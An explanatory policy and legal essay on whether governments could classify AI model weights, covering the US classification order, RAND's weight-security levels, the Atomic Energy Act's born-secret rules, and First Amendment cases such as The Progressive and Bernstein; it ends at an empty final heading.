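# Government classification and born-secret rules for AI model weights held by states

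## How classification works and why it is proposed for model weights

Classification is a government's formal decision that disclosing certain information would damage national security. Strict rules then govern who may hold the information and where they may keep it. Governments developed the system for secrets such as war plans, intelligence sources and codes. Some security researchers now think that model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, need similarly strong protection. A stolen copy of the weights works as well as the original, and governments and publicly funded laboratories now hold weights too.

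### What a thief gets

A language model converts text into numbers and combines them with its weights, through many layers of multiplication and addition, to predict the next piece of text. To train it, a developer runs this process over an enormous body of writing, measures how wrong the predictions were, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The result is a file containing the weights, and nearly everything the developer spent on data, chips and researchers' time went into producing it.

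Training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US policy research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). On those figures, which are now a few years old, $78 million would buy a thief more than 15 trillion tokens from a stolen copy of GPT-4. The thief would still need chips and some knowledge of the model's architecture (how its layers fit together), though RAND thought an attacker might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

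Theft also removes the developer's control over how the model is used. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that many of a model's safeguards are in the weights. Whoever has the file can therefore remove them and pass on an unrestricted version.

RAND also had a practical reason for concentrating on weights. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and developers often take their training data from public sources. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and most people who work with them never need to read the whole file, so defenders have a large file to monitor. Know-how is harder to protect, and securing the weights does little for it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the techniques that make models better. These are scattered across code, documents and people's memories, and someone can give them away in a short conversation.

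According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counted one, arguably two, leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none occurred, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

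### How governments come to hold weights

A government can get such a file by training a model itself, paying a company to build or adapt one, or taking a copy of a model that a company already sells. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, pushes US agencies towards all three. It tells them to adapt commercial or open-source models, and lets them customise models or develop their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. It also says that no company may be able to disable, degrade or materially change a system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Contract clauses are one way to secure that, but an agency that runs its own copy on its own machines is in a much stronger position than one that rents access over the internet.

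The number of copies would then grow. The memorandum gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to start exchanging data and models across several separate secure networks, and gave the White House 90 days to produce a plan for computing access, including new high-security AI facilities. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) described a directive meant to speed up adoption and harden the systems against foreign theft. Those aims conflict a little, since each extra copy must also be guarded.

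Testing before release is a possible but doubtful fourth route. Executive Order 14409, signed three days before the memorandum, asks developers of the most capable models to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access. Testers don't need the weights, because they can send questions to a model that stays on the company's servers. Even so, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

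### The classification rules, step by step

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set the rules that US agencies still use to classify information. The order was in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office that supervises the classification system, issued new appeal procedures under it. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) names the order as the source of the rules for Confidential, Secret and Top Secret information. The Public Interest Declassification Board spent 2025 evaluating structural changes to the system, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), but neither body mentions an amendment to the order or a replacement for it.

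Under the order, only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and others whom the President designates, and officials who hold the power by written delegation can classify something for the first time. A researcher at a government laboratory usually lacks this power. A contractor or grantee who creates something that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

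The official then has to find that four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to make the decision. The information must belong to the government in one of the senses discussed below. It must also fall into one of eight categories; the most likely ones for weights are scientific or technological matters relating to national security, the capabilities of systems, and weapons of mass destruction. Finally, the official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage.

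The classification level depends on the size of that damage. Disclosing Confidential information would cause "damage", Secret information "serious damage" and Top Secret information "exceptionally grave damage". An official who has significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one, and if there is significant doubt about whether to classify the information at all, the official must leave it unclassified.

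The damage test is difficult to apply to model weights. The order defines damage as harm to national defence or foreign relations, so a company's lost investment doesn't count on its own, and officials may not classify anything to restrain competition. The test depends on what someone with the weights could do that they couldn't do otherwise. An official would struggle to describe damage from the loss of a model if anyone could already download one about as good.

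A person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible after a background investigation (a finding commonly called a clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need that specific information for their government work (a condition called need-to-know). For exceptionally vulnerable information, a few senior officials can set up special access programmes with tighter rules and fewer people.

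The need-to-know rule is hard to apply to model weights. The order expects agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified, so that a reader can receive one part without the rest. Agencies can't divide a weights file this way, because no particular stretch of numbers holds the dangerous part. But people can use a model without having its file, so a sensible rule would probably let a few people access the weights and many more use the model. The order, written in 2009, has no specific provision for this.

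Agencies must also protect classified information from unauthorised access. In practice, this means keeping it in an accredited facility, which is a room, building or computer system that a government authority has inspected and approved. For example, rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence, known as sensitive compartmented information (SCI), must have walls, a floor and a ceiling that form a continuous, soundproofed barrier, with shielding to stop radio signals from escaping. If material is kept outside locked containers, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes.

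The penalties in the order itself are administrative, ranging from a reprimand to dismissal and loss of access, and they apply to negligent as well as deliberate disclosure. Prison terms come from statutes, mainly the Espionage Act of 1917. The act allows up to ten years in prison for passing national defence information to someone not entitled to it, and longer for delivering it to a foreign government.

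### Whose weights the order can reach

The order's classification rules cover information only if the US government owns it, controls it or produced it, or if someone else produced it for the government.

Weights that a federal laboratory trains for itself easily pass this test, since the government produced them. Weights that a contractor trains for an agency also pass, because the contractor produced them for the government. To be classified, the weights must still meet the other conditions, and the order separately bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. That rule alone would keep a laboratory's weather model unclassified.

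A company's own weights usually fall outside the order because the company paid for them, made them for its customers and keeps them on computers it owns or rents. An official cannot bring them under the order just by declaring that their release would be a disaster, however dangerous the model is. Congress has made one well-known exception to this approach, for nuclear weapons information (called Restricted Data), under a different law.

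The hard case is the company's copy on a government machine. The government neither owns it nor had it made, so whether it can be classified depends on whether the government has "control" of it, a term the classification order does not define. An agency that decides who may log in to the computer has control in an ordinary sense. But the terms on which the government receives models can make it look more like a borrower than an owner. Executive Order 14409, as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), subjects early access to requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.

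If the agency classifies its copy, the same weights remain on the servers the company uses to serve customers, and a thief would target those instead. Classification makes more sense once the agency has trained the model further for its own purposes, because the government has then produced new weights that exist nowhere else.

### The commercial alternative

Companies protect their weights without any of this law, and RAND's 2024 report gave them a scale of security levels for doing so. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and a military takeover. It scored how feasible each attack would be for five classes of attacker, with a security level for each class. It placed defences against each attack in the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry it out.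 Each level also includes all the defences in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying, an insider threat programme |
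| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | Hardware limits on the rate of output, four independent security layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers, protection equivalent to Top Secret/SCI |

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts agreed closely about the lowest security levels but hardly agreed about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights, with some insisting on a number in the low tens.

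*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) builds on the scale by proposing a way to move from SL3 to SL4, which is to increase the time an attacker needs to smuggle weights out covertly from minutes or hours to days or years. For the top level, SL5, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of detailed requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, on behalf of a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the leading laboratories. The requirements are meant for an attacker comparable to a thousand experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They want companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and they concentrate on what takes longest to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

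The design keeps the weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connections. Only tested and signed code may run there, and a physical limit on bandwidth would keep the weights from leaving even if every other defence failed. These restrictions might make it infeasible to train a model across several distant sites, because large amounts of data would have to be carried between them on encrypted disks.

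For building security, Thiergart and colleagues adapt the government's standard for rooms that handle sensitive compartmented information (SCI). In their version, "SL5-protected information" replaces classified information, the company's security chief handles accreditation, and a private five-tier vetting scheme replaces clearances. They call this scheme the strongest feasible private-sector approximation of government clearance but acknowledge that it may not be enough. Their first open question is whether companies can vet people well enough without government involvement.

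### Attackers and harms

RAND's security levels describe which attackers a system can keep out, while classification levels describe how much harm a leak would do. A Top Secret marking therefore doesn't directly show whether a foreign intelligence service could get in. US intelligence agencies are among RAND's examples of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. Similarly, an SL4 rating doesn't show whether a model warrants that much protection.

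So a state laboratory would not reach SL5 just by classifying its weights. It would gain things that a company finds hard to arrange, chiefly background investigations backed by state powers and the threat of prosecution for people who break access rules. Stealing a company's trade secrets is already a crime, so the threat of prosecution adds less than it might seem. The vetting is probably worth more, given how much RAND's experts worried about insiders. But vetting may not require classification, because the White House memorandum tells defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing companies, and these may include help with vetting staff.

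Secrecy is therefore worth having for a given set of weights only if the rule covers them, including any copies that stay with a company or sit in another country, and stops thefts by foreign services or insiders that good commercial security would not. That protection has to be weighed against the expense, the delay and the loss of capable people who cannot get a clearance or don't want one. Open research may also suffer when scientists can no longer examine, check or build on a model, and a mistaken decision to keep a model secret can take a long time to reverse. In August 2026 ISOO reported that more than 1,200 appeals were waiting before the panel that makes the final decision on declassification, over half of them because an agency had missed its own deadline.

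## The Atomic Energy Act and information that is secret from birth

The executive order on classification covers only information that the US government owns, produces or controls, and only after an official has decided to classify it. The Atomic Energy Act requires neither condition for information about nuclear weapons. Information that fits the Act's definition is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment anyone creates it. A similar law for model weights could cover the copy on a company's own servers, which the executive order usually can't.

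### The 1946 and 1954 Acts

Senator Brien McMahon's first draft, from December 1945, would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technical information. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* explains that legislators found the two too hard to separate. News of Soviet atomic espionage broke in early 1946, and members of Congress doubted that the Espionage Act was strong enough. The law they passed that August controlled almost all scientific and technical information about atomic energy under a new category called Restricted Data. A new civilian Atomic Energy Commission decided which cleared people could see it.

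By 1954 the government wanted American companies to build power reactors and had promised to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the definition of Restricted Data nearly intact but made it easier to release information. Under the 1946 Act, the Commission could publish data only if doing so would not adversely affect the country's defence and security. The 1954 Act allowed publication "without undue risk", which let officials accept a small risk for a good reason.

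The 1954 definition still applies. Unless the government has removed it from the category, Restricted Data means all data about:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and some kinds of uranium);
- the use of that material to produce energy.

Read literally, the last item makes the workings of every nuclear power station secret. Civilian nuclear power is possible under this law only because officials have spent decades removing information from the category.

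### Why no official has to classify anything

On Quist's reading, the government cannot make information Restricted Data. It can only remove information from the category, because the Act's definition already includes it. The Act doesn't forbid anyone to think of a bomb design, but the inventor may not pass it to an unauthorised person. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gave an extreme example in *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001): if someone scribbled a weapon design on a napkin, the government could in theory claim the napkin.

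In practice, classification is less automatic. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), officials presume that new information within the definition is classified until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification reviews it. The director then applies the tests in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* (RD is Restricted Data). The director can classify the information only if its release is reasonably likely to cause undue risk. The director also considers whether experts already know the information, whether it would help another country or terrorists build a weapon, and whether publication would benefit the public. If there is significant doubt, the director can't classify it. Quist, discussing an earlier version of these rules, doubted that the Act gives officials so much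 discretion.

In daily practice, information that the statute treats as secret from birth is kept secret until the government decides whether it should stay secret. When a private person generates the information without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may make that decision. They must do so in writing, and the department must announce the decision publicly without revealing the details.

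### Removal and access

Section 142 of the Act requires the department to keep Restricted Data under continuous review and to declassify whatever it can publish without undue risk. It also lets officials move some data into categories that are still classified but easier to share with the armed forces or intelligence agencies. One of these is confusingly named Formerly Restricted Data. Officials originally could not reverse such a move. According to FAS's *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"*, Energy Secretary Steven Chu complained to Congress in 2011 that this left some sensitive design information with too little protection. Congress changed the law in 2013 so that officials could make such information Restricted Data again.

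A leak does not automatically declassify data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, officials consider declassifying leaked data if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough. People with access are not allowed to confirm that information in the open literature is accurate.

Companies can work with Restricted Data if they have an access permit, which the Commission began issuing in 1955. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits* sets a normal term of two years, and employees still need individual clearances. The conditions are strictest for uranium enrichment. A permit holder in that field must license its resulting inventions to the government at a reasonable royalty, report on its work every quarter and let inspectors see its equipment. It also gives up any claim to compensation if the government imposes secrecy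 on its patent applications. AI companies would probably fight terms like these, but a born-secret law for AI would need some kind of permit to avoid shutting the industry down.

### Private inventions that became secret

The best-documented case is SILEX, a process that uses lasers to enrich uranium. An Australian company, Silex Systems, had been developing it since 1992, and the American company USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop it in 1996. In June 2001 the Energy Department announced in the Federal Register (2001) that the Secretary had classified certain elements of the process as privately generated Restricted Data. The owners didn't contest the decision. Despite the classification, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a commercial enrichment plant using the process, over the objections of the Federation of American Scientists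 and other arms control advocates.

FAS once called SILEX a unique case but later corrected itself. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, then the department's classification director, remembered at least one other case, involving a technology similar to atomic vapour laser isotope separation, which also uses lasers. A former director recalled that the government had treated some of a private company's laser fusion work as classified in the early 1970s. Weston-Dawkes also pointed to a 1972 notice in which the Commission told anyone working on isotope separation to report as soon as they had demonstrated a process, which suggests that officials needed inventors to come forward even with a born-secret law.

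Most inventors seem to have cooperated. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop their private research on gas centrifuges, and according to Quist all four did. He counts only one lawsuit against a private party that refused to comply, the 1979 case against *The Progressive* magazine. But the four companies were in a small industry that depended on government permission for nearly everything, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how an AI company would react if its main product became a state secret.

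### Models that contain nuclear weapons information

The Act may already apply to some AI models. The regulations treat anything in electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information as classified matter, so a weights file could qualify if people can get nuclear secrets out of the model. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that an open-weight model might be born secret when it absorbs such information in a retrievable form during training. For a closed model, whose operator can filter the answers, they think the secrecy might apply only to the outputs.

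That distinction makes sense for a member of the public typing questions, but less sense for theft. The operator's filter doesn't protect a closed model's weights once they are stolen, so the stolen file is as dangerous as an open one. Zhang and Henderson also suggest that perhaps only the weights responsible for the nuclear information would be secret. In practice, an agency would have to protect the whole file because it can't divide it up like a document.

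Who decides whether a model's output is classified also depends on where the information came from. If a model repeats a bomb design that the government already holds as Restricted Data, officials don't need to make a new classification decision. If a company's model produces a new design, the rules for private information seem to require the Secretary's or Deputy Secretary's signature. If a national laboratory trained the model, the classification director could decide. Applying these rules to models is partly guesswork, since their drafters had human inventors in mind. Extensive knowledge of physics alone should not make a model classified, because officials presume that basic science is unclassified.

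A person who discloses Restricted Data commits a crime if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. Zhang and Henderson warn that a developer's own public statements about nuclear risks could help prosecutors show that it had reason to believe this. The Attorney General can also ask a court to block a disclosure before it happens, which is the only time a court order would help with an open-weight model.

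Developers have trouble checking their own models, because only people with security clearances know which answers are both secret and correct. *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (Axios, 2024) reported that, from April 2024, specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, tried to get dangerous answers from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment. *NNSA teams up with AI company* (Salem, 2025) reported that the agency and Anthropic were also building a tool to flag possible nuclear misuse. Such work reduces the risk from outputs but does not settle the legal status of the weights. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds, since private conversations with officials may suit a few large companies but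 not smaller developers.

### The case for born-secret weights

Most of what people fear from capable models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, has nothing to do with nuclear secrets. Congress would have to write a law with its own definition to cover those dangers. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research and finds that no agency now has the power to do so. Mark and Scher think courts would demand clear authority from Congress for something so important to the economy.

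There is a good argument for extending the precedent to weights. A training run may produce new checkpoints every day, far faster than officials can classify them. A legal definition would cover each checkpoint immediately, along with every copy, wherever it was. Weights also suit such a law better than nuclear science does in one respect, because nobody will produce someone else's weights by accident or memorise them, whereas two physicists can independently discover the same fact and remember it. A law could therefore restrict the file and leave researchers free to discuss the ideas behind it.

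Keeping a technical result from a rival can also matter a great deal. In 1940 American physicists voluntarily withheld measurements showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, so they relied on heavy water, which they never obtained enough of. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

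Defining which model weights are born secret would be difficult. A physicist can usually tell whether a document concerns bomb design, but nobody can tell what a model can do by reading its weights, so the definition would have to rely on something else.

### Three draft definitions

Suppose a national laboratory uses public money to train a model with 400 billion weights on 50 trillion tokens of text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, by a common rule of thumb, so this model takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The laboratory saves a checkpoint after every trillion tokens and tests every tenth one. At checkpoint 34, the model becomes able to break into well-defended computer networks without expert help, but nobody knows this yet.

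Congress might define born-secret weights as:

- **Compute:** all weights that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, a threshold that a 2025 US export rule also used;
- **Capability:** all weights that enable a model to break into a well-defended network without expert help;
- **Funding:** all weights whose training the government paid for, wholly or partly.

| Checkpoint | Operations so far | Secret by compute? | Secret by capability? | Secret by funding? |
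|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random numbers) | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| 34 | 8.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No | Yes, but nobody knows | Yes |
| 40 | 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No | Yes, and a test shows it | Yes |
| 41 | 9.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No | Yes | Yes |
| 42 | 1.01 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The compute definition is easy for the laboratory to apply, because its engineers can log the operations, but much harder for an outsider who finds the file. The laboratory could also legally post checkpoint 41 online, though it is almost as capable as checkpoint 42. Anyone who then trained it for another 2% would create a state secret, perhaps without realising. Congress could cover every checkpoint from a run that was due to pass the threshold, but then the run's random initial weights would be secret too.

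A later test would not change a model's status under this rule, even if it revealed an alarming new ability in a model just under the threshold. The threshold would also go out of date. A team that found a way to train an equally capable model with half the computation would use only 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and stay below it. An agency could lower the number, but Mark and Scher describe a rulemaking process with two White House reviews of up to 90 days each, separated by a public comment period of 30 to 60 days. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process.

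The capability definition matches the actual danger most closely, but it loses the main advantage of a born-secret law, which is that people know at once what they must protect. In this example, the model becomes secret at checkpoint 34, but the laboratory doesn't find out until checkpoint 40. By then, uncleared staff have copied six secret files onto ordinary servers. An intent requirement like the Atomic Energy Act's would protect the staff from prosecution, but it wouldn't undo the copying.

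The problem is worse if the test at checkpoint 40 misses the ability, the laboratory publishes the finished model, and someone discovers the ability a year later through better prompting. On a literal reading, the weights were secret on the day of publication and every download was a leak. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The nuclear regulations partly address a similar problem by letting officials classify new information in a previously declassified field, unless it has already spread widely in the open literature. Congress could copy that exception, but the rule would then not cover the models that were already easiest to get.

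Developers would also need to know exactly which abilities counted and how the government tested for them, and the government might not publish this. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had not published its framework for AI models by mid-October 2026, so it was unclear which models the framework covered.

Funding is the simplest test because everyone knows the answer when they sign the contract, and no later discovery changes it. But the rule would make a publicly funded weather model secret and not a more dangerous private model. It would also add little to the executive order, which can already cover most publicly funded weights. The main change would be that no official had to identify any damage before the weights became secret.

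A better draft would copy how officials handle Restricted Data. Congress could make weights provisionally secret once training passes a low compute threshold, say 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A government office would then test them and release any whose danger was in significant doubt. In the example, secrecy would begin at checkpoint 5, long before the model became dangerous. That is only a tenth of the way through training, so the laboratory would need an accredited facility and cleared staff almost from the start. The testers would also have to work quickly, or harmless models would stay secret too. The scheme would still fail if the testers released a model and someone found the dangerous ability afterwards.

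### Fissile material and computing power

Secrecy has never been the only barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. The government classified the design, but Phillips couldn't have built the bomb anyway without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Mark and Scher note that there have been no widely publicised reports of a non-state group possessing a nuclear weapon, and they suggest that secrecy may have helped indirectly. The scarcity of the material probably helped much more.

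They also compare AI chips to fissile material, though they accept that the physical barriers to AI are much lower. The comparison works fairly well for training. If a chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, training the imagined model would keep 10,000 chips busy for more than four months, even if they always ran at full speed, so a country that can't get enough chips would struggle to train a rival model.

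Running the trained model takes only about two operations per weight for each token, or 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations for this model. At one byte per weight, the file takes up 400 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. A thief could therefore use the model with less than a thousandth of the chips needed to train it in a reasonable time.

Scarce computing power would still limit what the thief could do. Running a million copies at once, each producing 50 tokens a second, would take at least 40,000 chips. Restricting chips therefore adds most to the protection secrecy provides when a foreign government wants the model to do research or conduct cyberattacks on that scale. It would hardly hinder a few people with a server who wanted help with one attack.

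Weights are more like enriched uranium than a bomb design in that they are the product that took most of the money and effort to make. But uranium is physical, so guards can weigh and count it, and its owner has less of it after a theft. As Mark and Scher observe, people can copy and distribute weights at will. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that export controls on digital goods such as software have historically fared far worse than controls on physical ones. Physical scarcity would support a born-secret law for weights much less than it has supported the Atomic Energy Act, so the law would depend far more on how well holders guarded the files.

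## The Progressive lawsuit and the constitutional limits on secret weights

Even a well-drafted born-secret law for model weights would have to satisfy the First Amendment. According to Mark and Scher, only one American court has directly considered whether the government can stop someone from publishing information that is secret from birth. The case concerned a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, and it ended before any appeals court ruled on the question.

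### A bomb design from open sources

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for *The Progressive*, a magazine based in Madison, Wisconsin. It explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees. Zhang and Henderson think the way he combined public information revealed physics that few outsiders knew.

The magazine sent the department a copy and asked it to check the technical details. According to the judge's findings in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, officials decided that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite that part so that the rest could appear. The magazine replied that it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued on 8 March, and a day later Judge Warren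 temporarily barred publication.

Both sides accepted that some of the information was already public. The magazine argued that any diligent person could find all of it. The government argued that scattered facts can become dangerous when someone puts them together, and that the core of the article had never appeared in print. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had written publicly about the hydrogen bomb, supported the government. Warren agreed with the government because he found concepts in the article that he could not find in the public record.

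Judge Warren worried that the article would help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in developing a hydrogen bomb, though he didn't think that anyone could build one in a basement. He noted that only five countries had the weapon some 26 years after the first American test. He also couldn't see why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought his case was different, mainly because Congress had passed a specific law against disclosing Restricted Data. He also noted that the Vietnam study dealt with events at least three years old and that the government had shown little danger from it beyond embarrassment.

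Warren was still reluctant to issue an injunction. The Federation of American Scientists had urged the two sides to settle, warning that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren offered both sides a panel of five mediators, including weapons scientists and media representatives, and said he would issue the injunction if either side refused. He had issued it by 28 March, and as far as he knew, it was the first of its kind in American history.

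The injunction didn't keep the secret for long. While the case was on appeal, another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter that gave sources for the bomb's development, and the government dropped the case. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October 1979 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*). *The Progressive* ran Morland's article on the cover of its November issue.

Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, considers Warren's opinion a continuing precedent for classification decisions. The precedent is weak because a district judge's opinion doesn't bind other judges, and because Warren was making a preliminary ruling from written statements. The born-secret provisions of the Atomic Energy Act remain in force, but nobody knows whether the Supreme Court would let the government use them against a publisher.

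The injunction failed partly because other people could do what Morland had done. Nobody can reproduce a company's weights that way, so a court order against the one holder who planned to publish might keep the file secret if it came before the first upload.

### The test for stopping publication

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids publication in advance. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional and are far more suspicious of them than of punishment after publication. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court left a narrow exception for matters such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

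The usual test for national security cases comes from the Pentagon Papers case. Justice Stewart wrote that publication must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people" before a court can block it. Only one other Justice joined his opinion, though later courts have often relied on it. Justice Brennan would have required stricter proof, that publication would inevitably and immediately cause something comparable to endangering a ship already at sea.

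Warren said that the government had met Stewart's test, but his reasoning doesn't fit it very well. He found that the article could help some countries build a bomb sooner, not that it surely would. He stopped the article anyway because that mistake could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing publication might result in nuclear annihilation.

That is a reasonable way to think about risk, but it makes the test much easier to pass. By that reasoning, a judge who thinks a catastrophe would be a million times worse than a wrongful injunction should stop publication whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeds about one in a million. The government could make a case like that against many powerful AI models and much of ordinary biology. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for restraining speech over speculative risks, even existential ones, so they doubt that courts would accept it.

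In a case over model weights, the evidence would probably matter more than the size of the imagined disaster. A country that read Morland's article still needed a large industry to build the bomb, whereas someone who downloads a model can start using it almost at once, which would help the government show immediate harm. But, as under the classification order, the government would also have to show that the weights added to what people could already do with open-weight models.

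### Why weights may be easier to restrict than research

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, because people write them in programming languages, teach them in university courses and discuss them with colleagues. Weights come out of an automatic process, and nobody discusses trillions of them one by one. Mark and Scher see weights as instructions to a machine, not as a way for people to express ideas to each other.

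Research papers have the strongest protection. A law that classified AI research and stopped scientists from publishing it would be what Mark and Scher call a classic prior restraint. The government would therefore have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable harm each time it enforced the law against a publisher.

Courts would probably be more lenient towards a licensing system for releasing models, even if weights turn out to be speech. Such a system would be an administrative prior restraint, which can be lawful if it has clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and if the government has to justify each refusal. If judges decided that the rule was aimed at what a model does, regardless of any ideas it might express, the government would only have to show that the rule was closely related to an important purpose.

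If the rule did target particular content, such as instructions for making biological weapons, the government would need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think it could meet that standard. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government prohibit training for designated terrorist groups, including lessons in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that either group in the case was about to attack the United States.

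A born-secret law wouldn't automatically get this gentler treatment, because its ban lasts until officials lift it, while a good licensing system has a deadline. If Congress made weights only provisionally secret, it could set testers a deadline of, say, 60 days and let developers challenge a refusal in court.

### What the court decided in *Bernstein*

Mark and Scher support their view of weights with a case about encryption, but their account of it contains errors. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein invented Snuffle, an encryption method that Mark and Scher wrongly describe as a way to find security flaws in software. When he asked about publishing it, the State Department told him he needed an export licence. He sued, and in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) two of the three Ninth Circuit judges found the licensing rules unconstitutional.

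The disagreement that matters for weights is about object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Programmers usually write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into object code. The Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on object code, explaining in a footnote that Snuffle didn't involve any and that the court had no evidence about whether cryptographers used object code expressively. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, but they wrongly say that the court refused to protect it because it doesn't communicate with humans.

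The *Bernstein* court protected Snuffle's source code because experts had testified that cryptographers use such code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. It also rejected the government's argument that code loses its protection because it can make a computer do something. If a later court reasoned the same way about weights, it would ask how researchers use them. Mark and Scher's comparison might persuade that court, but *Bernstein* doesn't settle the matter in their favour.

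Other parts of the opinion help them. The majority said that much software is surely not expressive, and it distinguished scientific ideas from encryption products. Snuffle's source code took up fewer than four printed pages and couldn't encrypt anything by itself, because Bernstein had left out a necessary function. A working model looks much more like a product than Snuffle did. The dissenting judge went further and treated even source code as mainly a tool.

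The licensing rules were also unusually bad. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants couldn't ask a court to review the final decision. A law on weights that copied these features would be open to the same challenge if a court considered weights expressive.

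The opinion no longer has legal force. The Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999) announced the government's request for another hearing, and in September the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* reports that the government changed its rules before the larger group could rehear it, and the court dismissed the appeal in April 2000. Bernstein challenged the new rules until 2003, when the trial judge held that he lacked standing to sue.

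### The case that publishing weights is speech

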